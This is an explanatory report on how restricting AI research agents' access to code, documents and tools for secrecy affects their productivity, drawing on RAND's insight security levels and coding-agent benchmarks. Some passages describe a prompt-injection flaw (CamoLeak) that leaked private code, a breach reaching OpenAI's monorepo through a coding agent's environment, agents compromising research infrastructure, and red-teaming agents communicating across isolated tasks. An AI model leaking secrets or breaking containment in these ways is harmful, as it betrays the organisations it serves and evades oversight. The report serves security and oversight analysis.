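# The productivity cost of restricting AI research agents' context and tool access

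## What does it mean to restrict a research agent, and why would a lab do it?

A research agent is an AI model that works through a research task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a search engine. For example, it might edit some code, run an experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now give agents a large share of their own research work. To do that work, an agent needs to see much of what the company knows, including techniques that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. Restricting the agent means limiting what it can read or do, which protects those techniques but may make the agent worse at its job.

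OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents wrote research code, monitored training runs and diagnosed broken experiments, and one team stopped holding the office hours where researchers used to bring such problems. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An agent can hardly diagnose a broken experiment without reading internal code and logs, so the access that makes it useful also exposes the lab's internal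 information.

### What a lab can give or withhold

An agent's context is everything it can read while it works, including instructions, code, documents, data, messages and results. Code sits in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of their changes. There is usually also an experiment history, which records the settings, results, failures and notes from earlier runs. Internal messages contain much that nobody wrote down elsewhere, such as why a team dropped an idea. In a large company, all this far exceeds a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so the agent also depends on retrieval, which means finding and loading the few pieces the task needs. The agent may therefore miss a file it needs even when it has permission to open every file.

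A lab can also give an agent tools to run code, search the web, install software, start jobs on the company's chips or change shared code. It can restrict each permission separately. For example, an agent might be allowed to read the whole repository but no training data, see the results of past experiments but not the discussion around them, or run any code on a machine with no network connection.

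In 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

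Because a lab can withhold each permission separately, each restriction has its own effect on productivity. The cleanest way to measure any one of these effects is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component (here a tool or a source of information) and measures how much performance changes.

### What there is to steal

The research organisation RAND published a detailed study of these secrets in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term covers model architectures and methods for cleaning training data, improving a model after its main training, and running a finished model cheaply. It excludes raw datasets, public knowledge, and a trained model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make the model work.

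Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the finding that the compute (the amount of calculation) needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, over one year and a factor of 8 over two, so on this trend a lab two years behind in technique would need eight times the leader's compute to match it.

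*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the eight-month figure by fitting a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models on standard collections of text. The 95% interval is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out the later stages, where much recent improvement has happened.

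The gains behind this average were uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of them, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to one change, the move from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. At the performance level of a transformer trained with only 10^15 operations, the total gain was about 7.9 times. Most individual secrets are therefore probably worth much less than the eight-month trend suggests, a few are worth far more, and a thief with little compute gains least. This would favour restricting access to only the most valuable secrets, if a lab could identify them early enough.

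Valuable insights are no harder to steal than less valuable ones. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that an insight as compact as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A lab can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads.

### The agent as a leak

An agent that reads across all those places can also help someone steal data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a codebase can reveal material from a repository that its user has no right to open. The assistant has wider permissions than any single employee, so it can bypass the access rules. This can happen by accident, or an attacker can provoke it. One of their examples is CamoLeak, a flaw in the assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated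 in 2025. It let an attacker extract source code and access keys from private repositories by planting instructions in text that the assistant would read.

A case at OpenAI came closer to the labs' own secrets. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that researchers at the security startup Hacktron took less than 72 hours to get from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its internal monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects. They went through an employee's ChatGPT account and its environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading any of it, so the case shows that outsiders could reach the code but involved no theft. They noted that employees can also connect Slack and email to these services.

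Plumb concludes that security teams should distinguish what an agent can read from what it can change. Requiring a human to approve every change guards against sabotage but not against the theft of secrets, which takes only read access.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND framework has five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level is matched to a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. The framework's main tool is the compartment, a body of information open only to those on its access list. Compartments are based on the older rule of need-to-know, under which a person or agent gets only the information its task requires.

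| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | How the lab separates its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No compartments, only basic security |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informally: managers limit who gets what |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Formal access lists, which the company's login systems enforce |
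| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

The authors expect the first two levels to impose little burden, the third to bring noticeable constraints, and the last two to change how a company operates. For example, ISL4 rules out AI code assistants that run on an outside vendor's servers. These expectations rest on judgement, and of the 20 experts the authors consulted, most came from security and intelligence work and only one had expertise in AI research. The experts disagreed over whether the stricter levels are worth the burden. The study is more useful as a guide to stopping attackers, because it doesn't measure how much compartmentalizing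 work slows research.

The framework is also meant for people. Confidentiality agreements, travel rules and on-site living quarters don't apply to an agent, but file permissions and encryption keys restrict an agent at least as tightly as they restrict a person.

### One question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company where one team has a secret training recipe that reaches a given capability with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses training data, and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. She might give the question to an agent that has only her access rights. The RAND scenario doesn't include waiting times, so any figure for them is a guess based on the number of people who have to act.

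In the case with almost no security, a colleague has pasted the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. The agent searches the channel, finds the techniques, the settings and the analysis behind them, and answers in minutes. If it can also run code, it can test the answer on a different mix of data. ISL1 hardly changes the agent's access. The company now encrypts and logs its traffic and checks every login, but the recipe team's repository is still open to any employee, that employee's agent, and a thief with one stolen password.

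At ISL2, the agent loses open access to the repository. It can read the data team's own material but has to ask for the rest. The request goes to Dr. Chen's manager and then to the head of the recipe team, who sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, but not the recipe itself. That might take a few hours, or a day if somebody is in meetings.

ISL3 gives the two teams codenames, ALPINE for the recipe and SUMMIT for the data. ALPINE's owner must now authorise the transfer, and a cleared researcher writes a sanitised summary. The summary goes through a logged channel, which raises an alert because nothing has gone that way before. A wait of one to three days seems plausible. This is a form of brokered access, in which an intermediary answers a request with a limited reply instead of opening the source.

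Unlike Dr. Chen, an agent could also trigger the monitoring system just by working normally. The system treats a pattern of requests across compartments as a possible sign of spying, and agents work by asking many small questions. Thirty follow-ups in an afternoon is normal for an agent but would look alarming in a security log.

At ISL4 two ALPINE staff must approve the request, and the answer might take a week. A hardened system re-encrypts the summary under SUMMIT's keys and marks the copy so that the company can trace a leak to its recipient. The operating system then tags every document that draws on the summary and limits where it can go. For a human researcher this might affect a handful of memos, but an agent that writes hundreds of files could spread the restriction through much of the data team's work.

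At ISL5 the teams work in separate shielded facilities with no network between them, and Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her agent's question passes through administrators who may not see its technical content. Two researchers prepare the reply, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between the facilities on removable media under a two-person rule. The whole exchange could plausibly take weeks.

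A slow answer to a single question may not slow the agent down much, because it can do other work while it waits. The delays add up when each question depends on the previous answer. Ten such questions take ten minutes if each answer takes a minute, and two working weeks if each takes a day.

The other loss, which is harder to notice, comes from what the summary leaves out. In the RAND story, the summary is good enough only by assumption. Whoever writes it has to guess what the data team needs, and if the recipe's advantage depends on a setting they omit, the agent will not know to ask about it. Much of the productivity lost to compartments depends on how often that happens, which we can't learn from an invented example.

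One of the harshest rules may be easier on agents than on people. ISL5 forbids staff to work in two top compartments at once, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly hard on AI research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. A lab can run a separate copy of the same model in each compartment, with no retraining or cooling-off period, but it still loses the ability to combine ideas across compartments.

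### Secrecy and containment

These restrictions are meant to ensure secrecy, which means keeping information from an agent and therefore from anyone who controls it or reads its output. Containment means isolating a model so that it cannot reach systems outside its assigned environment. A lab can have either without the other. For example, an agent in a sealed computing cluster with a full copy of the repository is contained, but it can read every secret in the code. Secrecy without containment is also possible, as when an agent can browse the web but has no access to the recipe because it cannot open ALPINE.

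OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 were mainly meant to stop models from breaking out. In July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The rules it described in August call for stronger isolation around model-written code and for cutting riskier workloads off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline environments for training and testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still treats sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as the main safeguard during research.

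Containment mostly takes away tools and connections, while secrecy takes away knowledge, so the loss measured under one is at best a loose guide to the loss under the other. Cutting network access serves both purposes, because it hampers both escape and theft. A failure of containment can also be a failure of secrecy. OpenAI reported that its red-teaming agents, which attack the company's own defences to test them, found ways to communicate across supposedly isolated tasks, and an agent able to do that could carry a secret from one compartment into another.

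Secrecy rules and containment do not remove what a model learned in training, so if a model was trained on the recipe, the recipe may be available in every compartment where the lab runs a copy.

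## How much worse do coding agents do when they cannot see the relevant code?

Unless a model learned a lab's code in training, it has to find that code in the repository, and a compartment can block access to it. How much this hurts depends mostly on the task. An agent fixing a self-contained bug may lose nothing, while one that has to change code inside a closed compartment cannot finish the job. Between those extremes, the closest available comparison is an experiment in which an agent had access to either a whole workspace or one repository at a time. The agent completed 40% of tasks with the whole workspace and 36% with one repository at a time. For new features, the figures were 43% and 32%. The experiment had a different purpose, though, and no published study appears to have measured how many tasks an agent can still complete when part of a codebase is closed off by compartment.

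### How a missing file breaks the work

A coding agent usually starts from a written request, such as a bug report. It searches the repository for words from the request and opens the files that look relevant. It then follows the dependencies, looking up the code that these files use and the code that uses them. Once it has a plan, it edits the files, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again.

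Suppose a lab has a shared function, `time_limit`, that returns the maximum length of a training job in minutes, and someone asks an agent to make it return seconds. The agent searches for the function's name, finds two pieces of code that call it, and corrects both. The tests pass. But a third caller, in a compartment closed to the agent, still multiplies the result by 60 to convert minutes to seconds. For a two-hour job, the function now returns 7,200 instead of 120. The hidden caller turns this into 432,000 seconds, so the job can run for five days.

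With full access, the agent would have found the third caller in its first search. In the restricted repository, the same search returns only the other two, with no sign that one is missing. The test that would have caught the mistake is probably in the compartment too, so the agent reports success. If it knew the hidden caller existed, it could at least ask the compartment's owner to check.

The agent's code may also need to call code in the compartment, so the agent has to guess the names and formats that the hidden code expects. A wrong guess usually causes an error as soon as someone runs the two parts together, so people tend to notice it earlier, but the agent can't run that check itself.

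### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much of the necessary code agents retrieve. It uses 1,136 programming tasks from 66 public repositories, and experts marked the code that each task needs. They started from the project developers' own fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on. GPT-5 then tried five times to write a fix, given only the marked code. If at least one attempt passed the project's tests, the marked code counted as sufficient, and a second expert removed anything unnecessary. If every attempt failed, two more experts marked the task independently, and all three agreed on a final version. Marking a task took about 40 minutes on average, and the marked code averages about 460 lines in four files.

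Two scores compare the marked code, G, with the code that the agent lists as the basis for its fix, A:

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

Recall is the share of the marked code that the agent lists, and precision is the share of the agent's list that the experts marked. For example, if the experts marked 100 lines and the agent lists 200, including 60 of the marked ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%, which are almost exactly GPT-5's averages. The table shows results for four models, all running in the same simple agent program, on a subset of 500 tasks.

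| Model | Recall (lines) | Precision (lines) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 36% |

The two models with the highest recall also solved the most tasks, which *ContextBench* takes as a sign that retrieval predicts success. But this is a pattern across four models, and a better model may be better at both retrieval and solving tasks. A second comparison ran GPT-5 in five different agent programs. Recall ranged from 46% to 61% and success from 45% to 51%, and the program with the highest recall came fourth in tasks solved. With the model held fixed, finding more of the marked code did not reliably go with solving more tasks.

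This is partly because agents leave out code they have read. GPT-5 omitted 18% of the marked code it had opened from its final list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 omitted about 43%. A low recall score can therefore mean that the agent never saw the code, or that it saw the code and didn't use it. Only the first case resembles restricted access. The marked code is also enough for a fix but not strictly necessary, since an agent can sometimes guess a line correctly.

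Two of the failures show what happens when an agent never opens the code it needs. One agent, working on Requests, a Python library for web traffic, read two methods of a class but not the one that creates new objects, so it supplied the wrong kind of input and 26 tests failed. Another agent, working on the web framework Django, opened ten files but not the one that produced the error, and it rewrote the wrong part of the program. Both agents had permission to open the right code, but blocking their access to it would have left them missing the same information.

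*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test because the researchers actually withheld code. They asked GPT-5.5 to identify the security flaw that each of 111 code changes had introduced. The model succeeded in 27% of samples when it saw only the change, and in 75% when it also saw the related code, which averaged about 120 lines.

That 48-point difference is probably close to the largest drop that missing code can cause on such a task, because the model had no tools for looking elsewhere and the people who chose the extra code already knew what the flaw was. A restricted agent in a lab would normally still have access to most of the repository and lose only part of what it needed.

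### The same model with three views of Kubernetes

In May 2026 CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes software, published a test that changed only how the model could access the code. Claude Opus 4.6 had five minutes to fix each of nine real bugs in Kubernetes, which has millions of lines of code. In one setup, the model could only query a retrieval index, which returned short excerpts. In another, it could search and read a full local copy. A combined setup offered both but required the model to query the index first.

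The excerpts made the agent faster, at 76 seconds on average compared with about 145 in each of the other setups. But on one bug, the agent with only excerpts corrected one piece of sorting code and missed a second that needed the same change.

But a full copy of the code didn't prevent that kind of mistake. On another bug, both setups with a local copy found a partial fix already in the code and stopped there, missing another change needed to fix the bug. On the largest bug, all three setups fixed the central fault but missed the changes this required in connected code. All three did well when the bug report named the exact file and function. CNCF concludes that finding the relevant code was less of a problem than working out what else had to change.

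The engineer who ran the test graded each fix against the developers' own on five scales from 0 to 4, but describes the differences only in words, without giving the scores. Even with the scores, nine bugs would be too few to settle much, because a setup that fixed all nine could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%, using the usual 95% limit. The five-minute cap may also have hurt the slower setups, and one run with the local copy used the full five minutes.

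The larger problem for the question of secrecy is that the index covered the whole codebase. The agent with excerpts saw the code in fragments, but no part of it was off limits. The test therefore provides a little evidence of how much worse agents do when they see code only in fragments, and almost none of how much worse they do when they are denied access to some of it.

### When the code is scattered

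Many standard tests of coding agents require seeing only a little of the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 bug fixes from public Python projects, only 14% of tasks change two or more files, compared with 86% in the harder SWE-bench Pro, according to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, found that GPT-5 opened just one file in 54% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. On tasks like these, a lab could hide most of the repository without hurting the agent's performance, as long as the agent could still see the right file.

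Li and colleagues made the tasks depend on more of the code by rearranging the repositories without changing what the programs did. They routed links between files through chains of four intermediate files, hid the real file among lookalikes, and moved fixed values into separate data files. The agents still had access to everything, but the average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The number of files they opened rose from about five to 13, and they often kept exploring when they should have started to edit.

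The researchers then built a second set of tasks from the rearranged repositories, and the average fell to 25.3%. Three of the four kinds of task in this set are puzzles about the rearranged code, not bug fixes, so the fairer comparison is the fourth kind, bug fixes that span several files. The average for those fell from about 35% in the original repositories to 18% in the rearranged ones.

In one of the puzzles, the researchers erased the contents of an intermediate file but left its neighbours intact, so a careful agent could work out what belonged there. The models succeeded 17% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded only 11% of the time, but 82% when given a short description of how the repository had been rearranged. The description didn't identify the file or give the answer. In this case, knowing how the parts fit together recovered most of the loss. A lab's secrets may be harder to replace,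 since the erased file held only a link that its neighbours implied, whereas the code around a new training technique may contain no trace of it.

An agent that scores this low makes little use of distant code, so it loses little when a lab hides that code. If it solves 18% of the scattered bug fixes with every file open, closing files can lower its score on those tasks by at most 18 percentage points. But a model that is better at connecting distant pieces of code has more to lose. The eight models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the ones labs use now, so a restriction that would have hurt them little could hurt a current model much more.

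### Work that crosses repositories

Some coding tasks require changes to more than one repository. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 171 of them from public projects. It tested every combination of changed and unchanged repositories, and kept a task only if the program worked with all the changes in place and failed with any of them missing. An agent that could change only one repository would therefore score zero, however capable it was.

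With access to everything, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues asked it to change only one of two repositories, it solved 65% and took 19 steps on average instead of 33. It could read both repositories both times, so the difference comes from the difficulty of coordinating changes, not from hidden code. Mismatches between repositories caused 44% of the model's failures on the full tasks. An agent that couldn't read the other repository would have no direct way to check for a mismatch.

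Even a task that changes only one repository can depend on information from another. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu et al., 2026) studied 95 cases in which a new version of a software library broke a program that used it. In 57 of them, the developers' fix used a name that appeared nowhere in the program's own code. For example, the testing library JUnit renamed `@Before` to `@BeforeEach`. An agent can't deduce the new name from a program written for the old version, so it needs the library's code or release notes, or has to remember the name from training.

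### The nearest thing to a compartment test

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), the experiment closest to a real compartment, tested whether agents do better when they work on one repository at a time. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6-sol, attempted 89 tasks that each required changes in two or more repositories. In one condition, a single run could see the whole workspace. In the other, each repository got a separate run that could see no other repository. Every run received the same description of the full task, and a task counted as solved only if every repository passed its tests.

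The agent solved 36 tasks with the whole workspace and 32 with separate runs. It solved 12 tasks only with the whole workspace and 8 only with separate runs. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the overall result is compatible with no loss.

On the 60 new features, success fell from 43% to 32% when the agent could see only one repository. Eleven features succeeded only with the whole workspace and four only with separate single-repository runs. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. But on the 29 bug fixes, success rose from 34% to 45%, a difference of only three tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that seeing only one repository helps an agent concentrate on a defect, whereas a new feature often requires making the code in several repositories work together.

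The separate runs helped mainly by completing work the single run had left out. One task required the same change in the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a tool for the error-tracking service Sentry. The single run changed only the Go version, while the separate runs completed all three. Among the repositories where the single run failed, separate runs fixed 12 of the 20 it had left untouched, but only five of the 53 it had edited incorrectly.

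A lab could get this benefit without any secrecy by giving each repository its own run and letting every run read all the other repositories. The separate runs also had a larger total budget, because each could use as much as the single run. Together they made 297 requests to the model per task, against 95 for the single run. Both differences favoured the restricted condition, so the overall gap of 4.5 percentage points probably understates how much hiding code by itself hurts performance.

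One of the failures involved a reporting tool for the automation software Ansible that had to collect records from a separate service. The run with access to both repositories read the service's code and used its real table names and a field called `started_at`. The run that could see only the reporting tool searched for the service's code, then wrote a query that used a different table and a reasonable guess at the field name, `started`, which did not exist in the service.

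The separate runs couldn't ask each other questions. Agents in different compartments might be able to, but that may not be enough. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, divided an eight-step calculation among eight agents that could exchange messages but each held the instructions for only one step. All ten attempts failed because the agents never agreed whether to round the numbers at each step or once at the end. They discussed rounding every time, but the question fell between two agents' steps.

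A lab's compartments could also be harder to work across than the repository boundaries in *WideSWE*. Separate public repositories are often designed to work with outside code, whereas a compartment's boundary depends on what is secret and may cut through the middle of a program. The task description might also be partly secret, and the agent could lose feedback as well as code. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes closing part of a fluid-simulation program to a coding agent, and argues that if an intermediary reports only pass or fail, the agent loses the cycle of editing, building and correcting that made it useful.

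Finally, all of these benchmarks use public code, which the models may have seen in training, so an agent that can't open a file may still remember some of what it contains. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) altered the repositories from SWE-bench Verified without changing how they behaved, and success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the code and locating the right place in it. An agent wouldn't remember a lab's secret code unless the lab had trained it on that code, so hiding the code would probably reduce success more in a lab than these tests suggest.

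## When does a narrower view cost nothing, or even help?

Most of the code in a large repository is irrelevant to any one task, and experiments mostly support the idea that hiding it doesn't hurt an agent's performance. Hiding it helps mainly older or weaker models, which do worse when a text contains a lot they don't need. But most of the agents in these experiments could still open any file, and a compartment removes that option.

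### Needed text and surplus text

A task needs a piece of context if the agent can't do the work without it, except by luck. All other context is surplus. In the earlier example of the `time_limit` function, the third caller is needed, while the thousands of files that never mention the function are surplus.

What an agent has permission to read is different from what it has loaded into its context window. An agent might have permission to open 50,000 files and load only six. A lab can shorten the loaded text without changing any permissions, for example by replacing the record of the agent's earlier steps with a summary. The agent can still open a seventh file if it needs one, unless that file is in a closed compartment.

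*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) measured the effects of needed and surplus text separately. In one test, models answered questions about simple facts, such as people moving around a house, that were placed among passages from old books. Arjmandi gave four models 240 of these questions and then cut the text to a quarter of its length in two ways. A blind cut removed the middle, whatever it contained, while a careful cut kept every fact and shortened only the book passages.

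| Model | Full text | Careful cut | Blind cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The careful cut helped the two weaker models and made no measurable difference to the two stronger ones. The blind cut hurt all four, and it hurt the strongest most. As models improve, removing surplus text seems to help them less, and removing text they need seems to hurt them more.

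It isn't always obvious which text is surplus. In another test, where the model had to reproduce one reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower out of 100 after a cut that kept everything Arjmandi had marked as needed. The careful cuts were possible only because each test's structure shows which text matters, and a lab deciding what an agent may see doesn't have that information.

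### What a missing fact costs

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, attribute many failures in large repositories to missing coupled facts. These are facts in different places that have to agree, such as a function's name and the name its callers use. An agent can get such a fact by reading it or by remembering it from training. Let C be the set of coupled facts that an edit needs, R the facts in the agent's current context, and K the facts the model already knows. The number of missing facts is then

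D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

For example, if an edit needs five facts, and the agent has read three and remembers a fourth, D is 1 and the edit will probably be wrong.

To test this, the researchers built small programs with eight independent parts. Each part depended on a random number stored in a single file, and four tests checked each part. The researchers removed the numbers for some of the parts by deleting the file or replacing its contents with filler. The agent could not recover a removed number, just as it could not open a closed compartment. The median run passed all 32 tests with nothing removed, 24 with two numbers removed, 16 with four, 8 with six, and none with all eight.

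Four Claude models and OpenAI's Codex all lost about half their score when half the numbers were missing, and their whole score when all the numbers were missing. Some of these agents processed more than ten times as much text as others, but the extra processing recovered none of the lost score.

The loss is linear partly because the experiment was designed with independent parts and random numbers that no agent could guess. In real code, one missing fact could break many things, or an agent could infer it from the surrounding code.

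The same study shows how far a model's memory can substitute for reading. On four programs that used invented software libraries, no model completed any of 154 attempts without seeing the libraries' rules. With the rules and the code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the 12 requirements. A lab's secret code is like one of these invented libraries to a model that wasn't trained on it.

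Mohammadi and colleagues also added surplus text to a repository. Separate documents that the agents didn't need did no harm. Five of six runs succeeded with them, compared with four of six without. When the surplus code was inside files that the agents had to edit, only three of 12 runs succeeded. These samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, a compartment would do little to help an agent concentrate, because it would block separate files that the agent already ignores and leave the surplus code in the files it has to edit.

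### Do context files help?

Many software teams write a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells agents how a repository is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. The agent program typically loads it at the start of every session. If more context always helped, these files would make agents succeed more often.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested this in two settings. One used 300 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories that had no context files, so the agents generated their own. The other used 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written context files. The researchers ran four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

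The generated files lowered average success by 0.5 percentage points in the popular repositories and by 2 points in the less-known ones, compared with having no context file. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files did raise the cost per task, by 20% and 23% respectively, because the agents followed the instructions and so ran more tests and read more files. The code overviews didn't help agents reach the right file in fewer steps.

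The files may have added little because they repeated what agents could find elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the less-known repositories, generated context files raised success by 2.7 points on average across the three agents they tested. A lab might therefore be able to hide a document with almost no loss of productivity, as long as the agent can still find the same information elsewhere.

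Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The test had 288 scored runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no context file, with the full file in the prompt, or with a set of wiki pages they could open as needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of runs, respectively, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%, so neither the full file nor the wiki pages had a measurable effect on either agent.

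Khatri then examined the runs that had come closest to passing and attributed the failures to implementation skill. One task required a program to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a login failed. A general guide to the repository is unlikely to have prevented this mistake.

A sample this small could easily miss an effect that matters to a lab. Khatri's simulation found that the test had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, and a 13% chance of detecting one of 15. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The observed differences were small, and Khatri estimates that the true effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. But a 5-point loss would fit the data as well as no loss.

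Context can also save time without changing the success rate. One repository's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the warning took about 23% less time. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Khatri treats the result as exploratory.

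Neither study restricted access to the code. An agent without its context file could still read everything the file described, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when a lab hides the code itself.

### What happens as the supplied text grows?

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 64,000 tokens of code (a token is about three-quarters of a word) for each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The code included every file that the developers' fix had changed, along with a lot that the models didn't need. The models had to write each fix in a single reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none, although it solved 31% when it worked as an agent and looked up code step by step.

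Successful runs also used less text than failed ones. DeepSeek R1 averaged about 8,500 tokens when it succeeded and about 15,600 when it failed. The researchers conclude that agents succeed by breaking a job into short steps, and that models make poor use of very long inputs.

The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of losing tools. A model that must answer in one reply can't run a test or correct a badly formed edit, and many of the failures were badly formed edits, with wrong line numbers or files that didn't exist. The experiment also didn't test a short text with a single reply. The failed agent runs may have been longer because the tasks were harder.

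Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which one strong model's score fell from 29% to 3% as the context window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

Results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 suggest that newer models handle moderate lengths better, but the problem persisted into 2026 at a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog post from March 2026, lists scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro on a difficult retrieval test at that length.

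Agents can usually avoid such lengths anyway. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks while repeatedly condensing the record of their work. This kept the context to roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, and the models lost little or no accuracy. Performance on long software tasks didn't collapse even when the agent took only one action before each condensation. Short contexts are also cheaper. For three other models the researchers measured, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

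These agents loaded little into their context windows, but they had permission to search and reopen the files containing the long documents and repositories at any time. The result therefore supports combining a small context window with broad permissions, which does not keep secrets from the agents.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that shortening the context can also do harm. On tasks of two to 32 steps, each doubling in length cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agent kept its full history, and by about 50% when the researchers compressed it. Padding the history with extra text also lowered success, but didn't make it fall faster as tasks grew longer. The compression may have discarded details that later steps needed and the agent couldn't look up again, which would explain the difference from Belcak's result.

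### Why a compartment is different

An agent that loads only five files may have searched thousands to find them. Its success doesn't show that the lab could have blocked access to the others in advance, because nobody knew at the start which five would matter. A lab also has to set a compartment's boundaries before most of the tasks arrive, and it sets them to protect what a thief would want. For the agent, this may be closer to Arjmandi's blind cut than to the careful one.

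The risk grows with the number of files a task involves. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the developers' fixes changed an average of 1.2 files in SWE-bench Verified and 7.2 in 25 tasks selected from a harder benchmark, DeepSWE. If a lab closed one file in ten at random, a task involving one file would hit a closed file 10% of the time, and a task involving seven would do so 52% of the time (1 − 0.9^7). Real compartments group related files, so unrelated work would be much less likely to hit a closed file, while work on the secret itself would almost certainly hit one.

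Confining an agent to one area might still help if it made the agent a better specialist. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* tested a version of this idea on 105 issues. A coordinating agent could consult helper agents that each had access only to their assigned folders, but this did not measurably improve how well the system found the files to change.

Mohammadi and colleagues got mixed results from splitting work among several agents. On a tightly connected job, Codex succeeded in two of six runs when the work was split and in all three runs when it wasn't. On a set of unrelated fixes, every run succeeded either way, and Claude Code finished 30% sooner with the work split. A lab could get this speedup without restricting access to any files.

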